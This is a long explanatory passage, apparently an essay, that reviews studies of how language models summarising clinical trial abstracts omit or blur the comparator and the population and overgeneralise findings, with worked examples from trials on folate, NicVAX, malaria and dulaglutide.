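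The last column gives kappa, a measure of how often two raters agree. It is 0 if they agree no more often than they would by picking scores at random, and 1 if they always agree. With four scores to choose from, a kappa of 0.56 for population means the students gave the same score to about two summaries in three. For the comparator, they agreed on about four in five.

Agreement was low on the first 30 summaries that both students rated, so Joseph and colleagues rewrote the instructions. The students still differed substantially over populations and outcomes, and had to talk through their disagreements. The figures for the four PICO elements come from only 15 further summaries, which the students rated without discussion. Across all 75 summaries that both rated, agreement was lower for each of the four, ranging from 0.47 for population to 0.63 for the comparator. The 0.47 for findings comes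 from all 75, and the students never discussed those ratings.

Raters understandably had trouble scoring the population. To give a 2 rather than a 3, a rater has to decide that a missing descriptor is critical, and sensible people can disagree about whether age matters in a trial of a painkiller. The population scores are therefore weaker evidence than the comparator scores.

The students also forgave omissions that they thought unimportant. One summary of a trial comparing morphine with triamcinolone, a steroid, left out that both groups also got the anaesthetic bupivacaine. The rater wrote that this "doesn't seem very important" and still marked the intervention as accurate. For outcomes, the rating rules let a summary leave out minor measures and still score 4. A low score in FACTPICO is therefore a better sign that a reader would miss something important than a low figure for sample size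 in Trial Files, but the leniency may also make outcomes seem to be lost less often than they were.

### What an average can hide

GPT-4 scored 3.20 out of 4 for the comparator, but very different sets of summaries could produce that score, so it doesn't show how often the comparator was missing.

An average comparator score of 3.20 out of 4 doesn't show how many summaries left the comparator out. The average would be 3.20 if 27% of the summaries had no comparator and scored 1, while the rest scored 4. It would also be 3.20 if every summary had a comparator but 80% were vague about it and scored 3. A patient would much rather have the second set of summaries.

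The average does set some limits. Since no summary can lose more than three points on an element, the shortfall divided by three is the largest share of summaries in which the element can have been missing. It is also the smallest share that can have had anything wrong with the element at all. These are the limits that follow from the published averages:

| Element | GPT-4 | Llama-2 | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
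| Population | 29% | 43% | 23% |
| Intervention | 16% | 20% | 10% |
| Comparator | 27% | 43% | 19% |
| Outcome | 15% | 20% | 8% |
| Findings | 25% | 40% | 18% |

So at least 27% of GPT-4's summaries had some fault in how they reported the comparator, and at most 27% left it out. The percentages for the findings refer to individual results rather than whole summaries.

Llama-2's comparators averaged 2.70, below the score of 3 for a vague description. At least 15% of them must therefore have scored a 2 or a 1, meaning that the comparator was missing, badly wrong or lacking something critical. The same reasoning gives minimums of about 14% for populations and 10% for findings. The real shares are probably higher.

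The FACTPICO paper gives averages for these ratings but no breakdown by score, so the ranges can't be narrowed further from the paper alone. Joseph and colleagues have released their code and data, and counting the 1s in the students' ratings would show how often each element was missing altogether.

### Why the rates differ between studies

The two studies agree reasonably well on the comparator. Trial Files found it lost or wrong in 24% of summaries, and FACTPICO found some fault with it in at least 27% of GPT-4's summaries. The studies seem to contradict each other on the population, which was the element least often lost or wrong in Trial Files but GPT-4's weakest in FACTPICO.

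The most likely reason is the difference in what counts as a loss. For example, a summary might describe trial participants as "people with kidney disease" when the abstract specifies adults over 60 on dialysis. A reviewer with only two options can fairly mark the population as present and correct, since everyone in the trial did have kidney disease. A rater using FACTPICO's scale would probably give it a 3 or a 2. In one real case, the summary used "people" for the patients in a trial, all of whom had had a kidney transplant, and the student who rated it complained that it was vague and omitted the sample size.

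The two groups of summaries were also meant for different readers. The Trial Files model was not instructed to simplify, so it could repeat the abstract's description of the patients. The FACTPICO summaries were for a fifth grader or for people with limited English, and phrases such as "treatment-naive adults" are among the first that simplifying removes. If both explanations are right, models of this generation nearly always mentioned the patients but often described them too loosely for readers to judge whether the result applied to them.

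An earlier study, *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (Shaib, Li and colleagues, 2023), found that the comparator was missing far less often. In the study, text-davinci-003 wrote a technical and a plain-language summary of each of 100 trial abstracts. All the trials were published after the model's release, so it could not have seen them in training. Three people with medical training checked the summaries and found the comparator missing from only two of the technical ones and two of the plain-language ones.

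That is hard to reconcile with 24%, especially as the same model wrote the newsletter's summaries for its first few months. The questionnaire probably explains most of the gap. It had separate questions about the population, the intervention and the outcome, but none about the comparator. Annotators could pick "Does not describe comparator intervention" only after marking the intervention as underspecified. An annotator who read "52% of patients on the drug had relief" might well decide that it described the intervention perfectly, and never reach that option. Medically trained readers can also overlook a missing control group.

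The figures for sample size support this reading. It was an explicit option for the technical summaries, and the annotators found it missing from 41 of 100, fairly close to the 55% of Trial Files summaries where it was missing or wrong. The questionnaire for the plain summaries had no such option, and sample size doesn't appear among their omissions.

GPT-3's copying may also account for some of the difference. In over 70% of its summaries, at least a quarter of the sentences closely matched sentences in the source. A copied sentence that includes "compared with placebo" keeps the comparator. But text-davinci-003 presumably copied for Trial Files too. On balance, the studies that assessed the comparator directly deserve more trust, and they suggest that models from 2023 mishandled it in a quarter of summaries or more.

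| | Shaib and colleagues | Joseph and colleagues | Zorcic and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4, Llama-2, Alpaca | Mainly gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct |
| Trial abstracts | 100 | 115 | 96 |
| People checking | 3 with medical training | 2 medical students | 1 reviewer |
| Separate question on the comparator | No | Yes | Yes |
| Summaries with a comparator problem | 2% (missing) | At least 27% for GPT-4 | 24% |

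### Omissions against inventions

In Shaib and colleagues' study, omissions were more common than errors, although much of the public worry about language models concerns hallucination. Most of the omissions and errors were minor. The plain summaries had fewer omissions than the technical ones but slightly more errors.

Omissions can also do harm. In *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked six medical experts, each in their own field, to rate four-sentence summaries by GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT. The models summarised abstracts of Cochrane reviews rather than single trials. The experts looked for summaries that could injure a patient or lead to an unwanted change in treatment. They traced the potential harm to misread evidence, invented content and incomplete summaries, including ones with missing PICO elements. Invented content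 was rare, so misreading and incompleteness were the main causes. In the best of three set-ups, the experts judged fewer than 10% of summaries potentially harmful. These ratings are opinions of what might go wrong, and no patient acted on the summaries.

FACTPICO shows that models still invented content. The students found at least one added statement that wasn't factual in 31% of GPT-4's summaries and 38% of Llama-2's. Simplifying a text for a child encourages models to add explanations and advice that the source doesn't contain, so hallucination was a large problem in the kind of summary that patients are most likely to ask for.

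Omissions and errors can also overlap. One FACTPICO abstract describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 80 patients with Alzheimer's disease to melatonin or a placebo. Llama-2 wrote that "the medicine was given to 80 people with AD". A student marked this as a contradiction of the source, because only about half of the 80 got melatonin. The statement is false, but the model seems to have produced it by leaving out the placebo group. Any count of omissions and errors depends on how the person counting classifies such cases.

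Counting rules can hide omissions altogether. In a second check of their newsletter, Zorcic and colleagues looked for hallucinations in 30 summaries from September and October 2025, when the newsletter used GPT-4o mini and the longer prompt. They found a wrong or unsupported comparator in two summaries, a wrong sample size in one, a wrong primary outcome in one, and no errors in the population, intervention, blinding or use of a placebo. If a summary lacked an element that the abstract contained, the annotator wrote "NA", and only fabricated, incorrect or unsupported statements counted towards the hallucination rate. A summary with no comparator would therefore have passed, and the paper doesn't report how many NAs there were.

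In early 2025, 42 of the 43 newsletter subscribers who answered a survey agreed that the summaries were comprehensive and had the key information they wanted. A clinician had already checked the summaries, so the subscribers may have been right, but they would have had no easy way to notice if key information was missing.

### Later models

Newer models invent less information, but two studies from 2026 suggest that omissions have not declined. Neither study tests summaries of clinical trials, so they can show only that the tendency persists in related tasks.

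In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), researchers gave four models from Google and OpenAI 24 papers on whether a virus related to one that causes breast tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. The models answered a long questionnaire about each paper in November 2025. Seven experts answered the more specialised questions, with three experts on each paper. For 75 of the free-text answers, the researchers merged the three experts' responses into one reference and checked what each model had left out, got wrong or correctly added.

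| Model | Omissions | Hallucinations or distortions | Correct additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 | 0 | 51 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 0 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 2 | 62 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 66 | 7 | 62 |

The two stronger models did not hallucinate in these answers, but they omitted as much as the two cheaper ones.

The 68 omissions in 75 answers do not amount to a 90% failure rate, because each model was compared with three experts at once. The experts' answers overlapped with one another about as little as they did with the models', so any one expert would presumably have had many omissions too. Most of what the models left out was minor, and they made nearly as many correct points that the experts had missed. The more serious omissions were in answers about the papers' methods and limitations, where the models often didn't comment on the sample size or mention the country in which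 the study took place. Both help readers judge who a result applies to and how far to trust it.

The stronger models also made errors when asked to spot contradictions within a paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated or misread one contradiction, and GPT-5 fabricated or misread two.

The other study makes it seem less likely that omission is a side effect of writing briefly. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, Cox, Osorio Mosquera and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's models, mostly o3-mini from early 2025, to help review research on the body chemistry of people with long COVID. The models decided which papers belonged in the review, judged the risk of bias in 33 of them and extracted 23 pieces of information from each, such as the participants' ages. Their average accuracy was 92%, measured against answers that human reviewers had agreed on.

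Of the models' 164 mistakes, 83 involved overlooking relevant information in the source, 49 were misunderstandings and 14 were hallucinations. Some mistakes fell into more than one category. The models did worst on the time between a patient's infection and the study, which they got right in only 57.6% of papers. Most of these errors came from overlooking the information. Cox and colleagues suspect this was because papers reported the interval in many different ways, such as "time after exposure [months]" and "days after infection sampled".

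Half of the mistakes were omissions, even though the prompts asked for specific facts and left plenty of room for the answers. This is a reason to doubt that a longer word limit alone would fix the problem. However, the review included no randomised trials, and missing a fact when searching a full paper is different from leaving it out of a summary of one abstract.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, both released in 2025, are the newest models in any of these studies. Their results are weak evidence about models released in 2026. The rates for individual PICO elements come from even older models.

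### When the generated summary is the more complete one

All of these studies compare a model's summary with its source or with a panel of experts. But a patient may have to choose between the model's summary and existing human-written text, which can be worse.

ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, publishes a "brief summary" of every study for the general public. In *Readability Optimization of Layperson Summaries in Urological Oncology Clinical Trials*, Cano, Pannu and colleagues (2025) selected 20 trials that were recruiting patients with prostate, bladder, kidney or testicular cancer. They used Pub2Post, a commercial generative AI tool, to write a new summary of each trial from its registry record. They removed the headings from the 20 original and 20 AI summaries to make the AI versions harder to recognise. Two raters divided the 40 summaries between them and noted which parts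 of the registry record each one covered.

| Part of the record | Registry's summary | AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | 95% | 100% |
| Who can join | 80% | 100% |
| Who cannot join | 0% | 100% |
| Study design | 60% | 100% |
| Arms and interventions | 60% | 100% |
| Primary outcome | 80% | 100% |
| Secondary outcomes | 60% | 100% |

Eight of the 20 registry summaries did not describe what the groups in the trial would receive, but all of the tool's summaries did. This suggests that a purpose-built system can include every element in every summary, at least when it has a full record, and that language models do not inevitably omit the comparator.

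The comparison favors the tool in some ways, because its summaries averaged 551 words and the registry's averaged 120. The extra length is probably enough to explain the difference for the exclusion criteria, which can run to a long list that few people would try to fit into 120 words.

The raters also recorded only whether a part was present, not whether it was accurate. A summary that named both treatments without making clear which was the comparator could still have received credit for "arms and interventions". Llama-2's sentence about dexamethasone and diclofenac working together would arguably have passed. All 20 trials were still recruiting and had no results, so the tool's perfect score covers the population, the treatments and the planned outcomes, but not the evidence of effect.

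## Losing the comparator

In FACTPICO, all three models described the comparator less accurately, on average, than the treatment being tested. The example Joseph and colleagues discuss in most detail is GPT-4's summary of a trial about genes and diet. Most of the summary's sentences are true or nearly true, but a reader can't tell from them what the researchers compared.

### The folate trial

The gene MTHFR affects how the body processes folate, a B vitamin found in green leafy vegetables. Some people have a version that lowers the folate in their blood and may raise their risk of heart disease. In *The impact of MTHFR 677C → T risk knowledge on changes in folate intake*, O'Donovan, Walsh and colleagues (2016) asked whether people who learn they have this version start to eat more folate.

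Their data came from Food4Me, a six-month trial that seven European centres ran over the internet. It assigned people by chance to one of four kinds of dietary advice:

- general healthy eating advice (the control group)
- personal advice based on what they ate
- personal advice based on what they ate and their physical characteristics
- personal advice based on both of these and their genes

Only people in the last group learned which version of MTHFR they had. The main analysis split that group by version and compared both parts with the control group.

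| Group | People | Folate at the start | Folate after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-based advice, has the risk version | 178 | 412 | 427 |
| Gene-based advice, doesn't have it | 141 | 391 | 410 |
| General advice | 309 | 410 | 410 |

The folate figures are average micrograms per 10 megajoules of food energy, roughly a day's intake. The changes did not differ significantly among the three groups.

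GPT-4's summary of the abstract has five sentences and never mentions the general advice.

| GPT-4's sentence, paraphrased | Checked against the published trial |
|---|---|
| The study asked whether people who know they have a risky gene eat better. | True, but it doesn't specify better than whom. |
| It looked at folate, which is good for the heart. | The first half is true. The second is too confident, since O'Donovan and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that folate and other B vitamin supplements prevent heart disease. |
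| Participants learned whether they had the gene. | False for the 309 people in the control group, about half of those in the main analysis. |
| People with the gene ate no more or less folate than people without it. | Roughly true. The trial found no significant difference in how much their intake changed. |
| So knowing about the gene didn't make people eat better. | Close to the published conclusion, but it doesn't follow from the sentence before. |

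The last step fails because everyone described in the fourth sentence knew their result. To find out whether knowing changes what people eat, researchers need to compare them with people who don't know. Suppose both gene groups had raised their intake to 500 while the control group stayed at 410. GPT-4 could still have written that people with and without the gene ate the same amount, but its conclusion would have been wrong. Only the control group's figures provide evidence against that possibility.

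GPT-4 also kept the weaker comparison, which was between the two gene groups. The researchers could randomly assign the advice but not the genes, and the gene groups also differed in where they lived. Of those with the risk version, 19% lived in Germany, compared with 8% of the others.

The control group isn't a perfect comparator either, because it received no personal advice. If the gene groups had done better, the personal attention might have been the reason. O'Donovan and colleagues therefore also compared the gene groups with people who got personal advice without the genetic result, and again found no difference. This result matters to anyone thinking of paying for a gene-based diet service, which is what Food4Me imitated. Such a reader can't learn it from the summary, which doesn't indicate that the trial included other kinds of advice.

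The omission comes partly from the abstract, which includes the control group in its methods and results but compares only people with and without the risk version in its conclusion. A doctor who read only the conclusion would also have missed the control group.

Despite the omissions, the reader ends up with roughly the right answer about genetic knowledge, so Joseph and colleagues overstate slightly when they write that the omissions make "understanding the actual result impossible". But the reader has no good reason to believe that answer. A sound summary would have been no longer than the flawed one: "Advice based on a gene test did not clearly raise people's folate intake more than general healthy eating advice did, whether or not they had the risk gene."

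### The control group disappears

In the folate summary, a different comparison replaced the control group, but some summaries leave out the comparator without replacing it. NicVAX was a vaccine intended to help smokers quit by making them produce antibodies to nicotine. GPT-4's summary of a NicVAX trial, which Joseph and colleagues reproduce in full, says that people who took the vaccine and produced lots of antibodies "were more successful in quitting smoking", but doesn't mention the placebo.

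The abstract compares the vaccinated people who produced the most antibodies with the placebo group, but a reader of the summary will probably assume the comparison is with vaccinated people who produced fewer. Of the 30% of vaccinated people with the highest antibody levels, 24.6% stayed off cigarettes for eight weeks, compared with 12.0% of people on the placebo. A reader who assumes that hardly anyone quits without the vaccine would credit it with about twice the difference the trial found.

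Leaving out the placebo group also hides a weakness in the evidence. The trial assigned the vaccine at random, but people who responded strongly to it may differ from other smokers in ways that make quitting easier. A reader who saw that the trial had compared the 30% who responded most strongly with everyone on placebo could at least ask about the other 70%. The abstract also includes a fairer comparison, in which people who got five injections of the higher dose quit significantly more often than those on placebo. GPT-4 turned this into a claim about the "best way to use" the vaccine. NicVAX later missed its goals in phase III trials, the large trials that come before approval, according to *Immunotherapies for the Treatment of Drug Addiction*.

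A summary can lose the comparator even when it copies the source's wording. Another abstract in FACTPICO describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 261 patients with high blood pressure in the lungs caused by old clots to the drug riociguat or a placebo. Alpaca's summary closely follows one sentence of the abstract, about comparing riociguat's effects in patients whom surgeons could not operate on or whose disease had persisted or returned after surgery. It leaves out the placebo, which appears in a different sentence. A reader who sees "compared" followed by two kinds of patients may well think the trial compared them with each other. That comparison would show which group responds better to riociguat, but not whether the drug works better than a placebo.

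### The comparator loses its name

A summary can mention the comparator without making clear what it was. One FACTPICO abstract describes a trial that compared transcranial direct current stimulation, which passes a weak current through the scalp, with a sham (fake) version. The summary refers to an area of the brain being "stimulated in a different way", which suggests a second real treatment, and the expert marked the comparator as missing. If real and sham stimulation had done equally well, a reader would conclude that both methods work, even though the trial would have given no evidence that real stimulation does.

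A summary can turn an active drug into "another treatment" in the same way. Joseph and colleagues don't print a clear example of this, but they print a similar one involving doses. Forty patients with a short-lived psychotic disorder received either 20 mg or 5 mg of haloperidol a day. GPT-4 described these as "bigger or smaller amounts", and the rater objected that the smaller amount could be any dose. If the two groups had done equally well, a reader might decide that any reduction in dose is safe, although the trial tested only one reduction.

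The comparator drug's name matters most to people who already take it. Someone on chloroquine who reads that a new malaria drug beat "another treatment" can't tell whether the trial gives them a reason to switch. They may also assume the other treatment was the best one available, when it could have been an old drug that doctors rarely use.

### Several groups become two

Researchers studied whether variants near a gene called IRS1 affected how people responded to weight-loss diets with different proportions of nutrients such as fat and carbohydrate. According to the abstract, they randomly assigned 738 overweight or obese adults to one of four diets. GPT-4 wrote that the researchers took overweight people and "split them into two groups".

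The number of diets matters because the result depended on the diet. *Gene–Lifestyle Interactions in Obesity* reports that people with one version of the gene lost more weight, and had a greater improvement in their response to insulin, on the diet that was high in carbohydrate and low in fat. Averaged over everyone, weight loss was similar on all four diets, according to *Is There an Ideal Diet?*

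A reader who hears of two groups will probably imagine dieters and non-dieters, or a good diet and a bad one. Either picture could lead to a conclusion that the trial doesn't support. People with the favourable version of the gene could conclude from the first that dieting in general works better for them, or from the second that one diet was better for everyone.

### An add-on becomes a treatment in its own right

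In an add-on trial, everyone gets a standard treatment and some people also get a new one. The comparator is the standard treatment alone, so the result shows only what the new treatment adds. In the dexamethasone trial described earlier, everyone got the painkiller diclofenac. If a summary reported only that dexamethasone reduced pain after surgery, patients might think they could take it instead of diclofenac.

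Llama-2's sentence about melatonin and Alzheimer's disease could mislead readers in a similar way. It leaves out the placebo group and the abstract's description of melatonin as "add-on", meaning that patients took it on top of other treatment. A family could conclude that melatonin can replace a relative's existing drugs, which the trial didn't test.

The shared treatment matters even when both groups also get something new. In the trial described earlier, which compared morphine with a steroid for arthritis of the knee, both groups also got the anaesthetic bupivacaine. According to the abstract, morphine was "as effective as" the steroid. But if the anaesthetic provided most of the relief, the groups would have done about equally well even if neither morphine nor the steroid did much. GPT-4 wrote that a morphine injection could help "granny or grandpa" with their arthritis. To know whether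 morphine itself helps, a reader would need a comparison with bupivacaine alone.

### A change in one group replaces the difference between groups

GPT-4 summarised a trial of an exercise programme by reporting that the men who did it "felt better" after three months. This describes how one group changed over time, but the trial's result is how that change compared with the control group's.

*Effectiveness of the physical activity promotion programme on the quality of life* (Martín-Valero, Cuesta-Vargas and Labajos-Manzanares, 2013) reports a trial that recruited 100 inactive people in Spain. Half exercised for an hour twice a week, and the other half got a leaflet of health advice. Seventy-five people finished the trial, 31 of them men. Two results among the men show why the control group matters.

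| Average change in men | Exercise | Leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of life (scale from 0 to 1) | +0.02 | −0.24 |
| Air breathed out after a full breath (litres) | +0.73 | +0.82 |

On these figures, quality of life barely changed in the men who exercised (the 95% confidence interval for their change runs from −0.18 to 0.23). The groups differed mainly because the men given the leaflet got worse. Exercise may have protected the men who did it from a similar decline, or the gap may be due to chance in such a small sample. Either way, inactive men who read "felt better" may expect an improvement that the exercisers' scores don't show.

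Looking only at the exercise group would have misled readers about breathing in a different way. The men who exercised gained 0.73 litres, but the control group, who got a leaflet, gained slightly more. GPT-4 reported "no change in how they breathed". That gets the practical message right, but it describes a lack of significant difference between the groups as a lack of change.

Several signs in the published table look like misprints, so these figures need some caution. Martín-Valero and colleagues also state in their abstract that men's quality of life increased, and GPT-4 may have repeated that claim.

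### Non-inferiority trials

Leaving out the comparator does the most damage in summaries of non-inferiority trials, where a new treatment only has to come within a set margin of an existing one. If a summary of a placebo trial omits the placebo, readers who assume that the drug beat no treatment are close to the truth. The same assumption is wrong for a non-inferiority trial, because the comparator is usually an active treatment. Readers also can't judge how good a drug is from the finding that it is "not much worse" unless they know what it was compared with.

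In *Dihydroartemisinin-piperaquine versus chloroquine to treat vivax malaria in Afghanistan*, Awab, Pukrittayakamee and colleagues (2010) tested a newer drug combination against chloroquine, Afghanistan's standard drug for vivax malaria. They chose a non-inferiority design because they expected chloroquine to work well, leaving little room for improvement. They gave each treatment to 268 patients and counted how many had malaria parasites in their blood again within 56 days.

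The margin was five percentage points, so the confidence interval had to rule out a recurrence rate five or more points higher with the new combination than with chloroquine. If the difference is chloroquine's rate minus the new combination's, the lower end of the interval had to be above −5. If it was also above 0, the new combination was better than chloroquine.

| Analysis | Difference in recurrence | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
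|---|---|---|---|
| Planned analysis | 6.1 points | 2.6 to 9.7 | Non-inferior, and better |
| Counting every patient lost to follow-up as a recurrence | 1.5 points | −3.3 to 6.3 | Non-inferior, but not clearly better |

The new combination passed the second analysis, even though that analysis is deliberately harsh and more patients on the combination had been lost to follow-up. But "works as well as chloroquine" would be a loose description of that result, because the interval includes the possibility that the combination is up to 3.3 points worse.

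The margin can allow a large difference. Awab and colleagues planned the trial assuming that chloroquine would fail in 5% of patients. With a five-point margin, a drug that failed in almost 10% could have passed if the trial were large enough. A patient who reads "works as well as" would hardly expect nearly twice as many failures. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the new drug offers in return, such as a lower price or fewer side effects, so the reader needs the margin as well as the comparator's name.

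The reader also needs to know how well the comparator worked. In the Afghan trial's planned analysis, malaria came back in 8.9% of patients on chloroquine. *A Randomized Comparison of Chloroquine versus Dihydroartemisinin–Piperaquine for the Treatment of Plasmodium vivax Infection in Vietnam* tested the same two treatments in 128 patients, and 47% of those on chloroquine had an adequate response, compared with 66% on the newer combination. The trials defined success differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, a drug that matched chloroquine would have succeeded in about half of the Vietnamese patients and about nine in ten of the Afghan ones, and a summary could call it "as good as standard treatment" in both cases.

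Llama-2's summary of the Afghan trial did name the comparator. It described the new combination as better than chloroquine at preventing malaria from coming back, as the planned analysis found. But a patient might conclude that chloroquine no longer works. Both treatments had cured every patient by day 28, and the new combination prevented more recurrences over the following month. Awab and colleagues concluded that chloroquine was still effective in Afghanistan.

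## Losing or widening the population

The Afghan and Vietnamese malaria trials compared the same two treatments, yet chloroquine did much worse in Vietnam. Suppose a summary names both treatments but reports the Afghan result as a finding about "people with vivax malaria". This widens the population from patients in Afghanistan to patients everywhere, so a patient in Vietnam who reads the summary will trust chloroquine too much.

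### Missing and widened populations

A summary loses the population if it omits who took part, as in "The drug reduced severe flares from 14% to 8%." It widens the population if its description of the participants also fits people the trial left out. For example, if a trial enrolled 800 people with a severe form of joint disease, describing them as "people with joint disease" is too broad because it also covers people with a mild form.

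Widening the population is harder to notice than leaving it out, because a reader who sees no population can at least ask who was in the trial. A reader with mild disease who sees "people with joint disease" is likely to assume that the trial included people like them.

Summaries can widen a population by dropping several kinds of detail:

- Age: "children with diabetes" includes toddlers, even if the trial enrolled only teenagers.
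- Severity or type of disease: Tang and colleagues found in 2023 that models' summaries could leave out the subtype of a disease.
- Earlier treatment: a summary of the riociguat trial that dropped its patients' surgical history would also cover people whom an operation might help.
- Setting: the Senegal trial took place in government district health centres, and its strategy might add less in a hospital that already follows its patients closely.

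If a drug works equally well at 20 and at 70, a summary that drops the trial's age limit of 60 misreports the trial but doesn't mislead readers about the drug. But the trial doesn't show whether the drug works equally well outside that limit. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs Do Not See Age* that treatments that are safe for adults may harm children or fail in older people. Even where the relative benefit is the same in the wider population, the absolute benefit may be much smaller, as in the earlier calculation for mild joint disease.

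### How a generic widens a claim

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, define generics as present-tense statements that describe results as if they applied to a whole category, with no quantifier such as "many" or "75%" attached to the subject. "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" is a generic, but adding "many" before "statins" would make it a quantified statement. Generics can be true despite exceptions. For example, "ducks lay eggs" is true, although male ducks and ducklings don't.

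Generic statements are very hard to prove false because they tolerate exceptions. The 32 people in the invented trial who took the drug and had a flare anyway don't disprove "The drug prevents flares in joint disease." A finding that the drug does nothing for mild disease probably wouldn't disprove it either, since a defender could say that the sentence was only about the usual case.

Readers, however, interpret generics broadly. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which undergraduates took generics to refer to almost every member of the category. So a model can write a sentence that can't fairly be called false but that readers will take as a much broader claim than the trial supports.

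People use generics because they are short and easy to understand. After a dozen large trials in different populations, "statins reduce cardiovascular events" may be the best available summary, but one trial seldom justifies such a general claim.

### Generalised conclusions in 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee measured how often models make this kind of shift. They collected 200 abstracts, half from four leading medical journals and half from general science journals, along with 100 full articles reporting clinical studies. Ten models produced 4,900 summaries, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of articles.

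Two researchers then looked at how each text worded its results. They coded a text as "generalised" if it contained at least one of the following:

- a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, where a past-tense version would have described only the people studied
- a recommendation, such as "CBT should be recommended for OCD patients"

Any other text counted as "restricted". A third researcher independently coded 100 texts without knowing which came from models, and agreement was high (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95).

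Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were already generalised. The table gives the results when the models received a simple request for a summary.

| Model | Generalised summaries, out of 100 | Difference from the abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| *Older models* | | |
| Claude 2 | 19 | −1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | +14 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | +30 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | +31 |
| *Models tested in March 2025* | | |
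| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | +11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | +20 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | +21 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | +26 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | +45 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | +69 |

Across all the prompts that Peters and Chin-Yee tried, the difference ranged from 26 to 73 points for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, and from −1 to 20 for the Claude models. (Asking for accuracy made most models worse, while a setting that makes output less random helped.)

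These differences are net figures, so they slightly understate how often the models broadened the abstracts. ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the medical abstracts and narrowed three, for a difference of 45. Only 80 abstracts were restricted to begin with and could therefore be broadened, and ChatGPT-4o broadened 60% of those. LLaMA 3.3 broadened 89% of them, DeepSeek 36% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 18%.

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because none of its three versions differed significantly from the original abstracts. That is weak reassurance for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which raised the number of generalised conclusions from 20 to 40. ChatGPT-4.5 was worse by only one summary, yet they list it among the models that did differ significantly. The p-values were 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, and neither meets the stricter threshold of 0.025 that they set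 for this analysis.

Newer models generally did worse than older ones. The number of generalised summaries rose with each version of Claude and from LLaMA 2 to LLaMA 3.3, though ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo. Part of the rise may come from how the researchers accessed the models. They used APIs for the older models in the table and chat websites for most of the newer ones, and the websites add hidden instructions and settings.

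### The comparison with human experts

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the 100 clinical articles with experts' summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries were significantly more likely than the articles to be generalised, but the experts' summaries were not. The odds of being generalised were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

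The paper describes an odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", which is a common misreading. If 30% of the experts' summaries were generalised, for example, that odds ratio would mean about 68% of the models' summaries were, a little over twice the rate.

The three models behind the combined figure also differed widely. Compared with the experts, the odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo used through its API, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Claude wasn't included. The experts were specialists writing for other doctors, so they don't represent human writers in general. A university press office has more reason to oversell a result and might have done worse than some of the models.

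### Tense and population

The coding depends on grammatical form. Peters and Chin-Yee say they used the original text as the standard and didn't judge whether a broader claim was warranted.

Tense matters even more than the three categories suggest. Every generic is in the present tense by definition, and so are most recommendations. In the paper's breakdown for the four older models, the number of summaries that broadened a conclusion equals the number that moved a result from the past tense to the present, for every model and every prompt. The headline rates are therefore, in effect, rates at which models switched to the present tense.

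Changing the past tense to the present sometimes loses nothing about the population. One abstract reported that, among adults with obesity, weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers than no surgery. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated" but still mentioned the adults with obesity and the comparison with nonsurgical care. A patient would learn the same thing from either version, though Peters and Chin-Yee give DeepSeek's as an example of overgeneralisation.

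Another of their examples widens the population. A trial compared aspirin with the anticlotting drug enoxaparin in people having a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis, and aspirin led to more blood clots within 90 days. LLaMA 3.3's conclusion was that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations. This leaves out the restriction to osteoarthritis, so it also covers people who need a hip replacement because of a fracture.

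The coding can also miss widening. The earlier summary of the invented trial left out the word "severe", but it would probably be coded as restricted because it is in the past tense and full of numbers.

For these reasons, 26% to 73% is a poor estimate of how often summaries misdescribe who was in a trial, and the true rate could be higher or lower. Peters and Chin-Yee have posted online the generalised conclusions they found, so other researchers could check how many omit an age limit, a stage of disease or an earlier treatment.

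Grawitch, in the Substack post *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects more broadly that abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a scientific paper, and that the discussion sections of the same papers routinely generalise further than the chatbots did. Readers expect a summary to explain what a finding means, so on this view some of the "errors" are explanations that a summary should include.

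Grawitch is right that the study can't separate exaggeration from reasonable inference, but the objection is less convincing for summaries that patients and doctors use to choose treatments. Readers can't judge whether a finding in teenagers reasonably extends to adults unless they know that the trial enrolled teenagers, and a summary that generalizes without saying so omits that fact. A writer who thinks the finding applies more widely can say who took part and then argue that it does.

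### Dulaglutide in young people

Peters and Chin-Yee's main medical example comes from a trial of dulaglutide, a weekly injection for type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in youths with the disease. The trial's conclusion was that either of two doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, whether or not the youths were also taking metformin or long-acting insulin, and that the drug had no effect on body mass index.

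| Left out | What happened in the trial | What a reader might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
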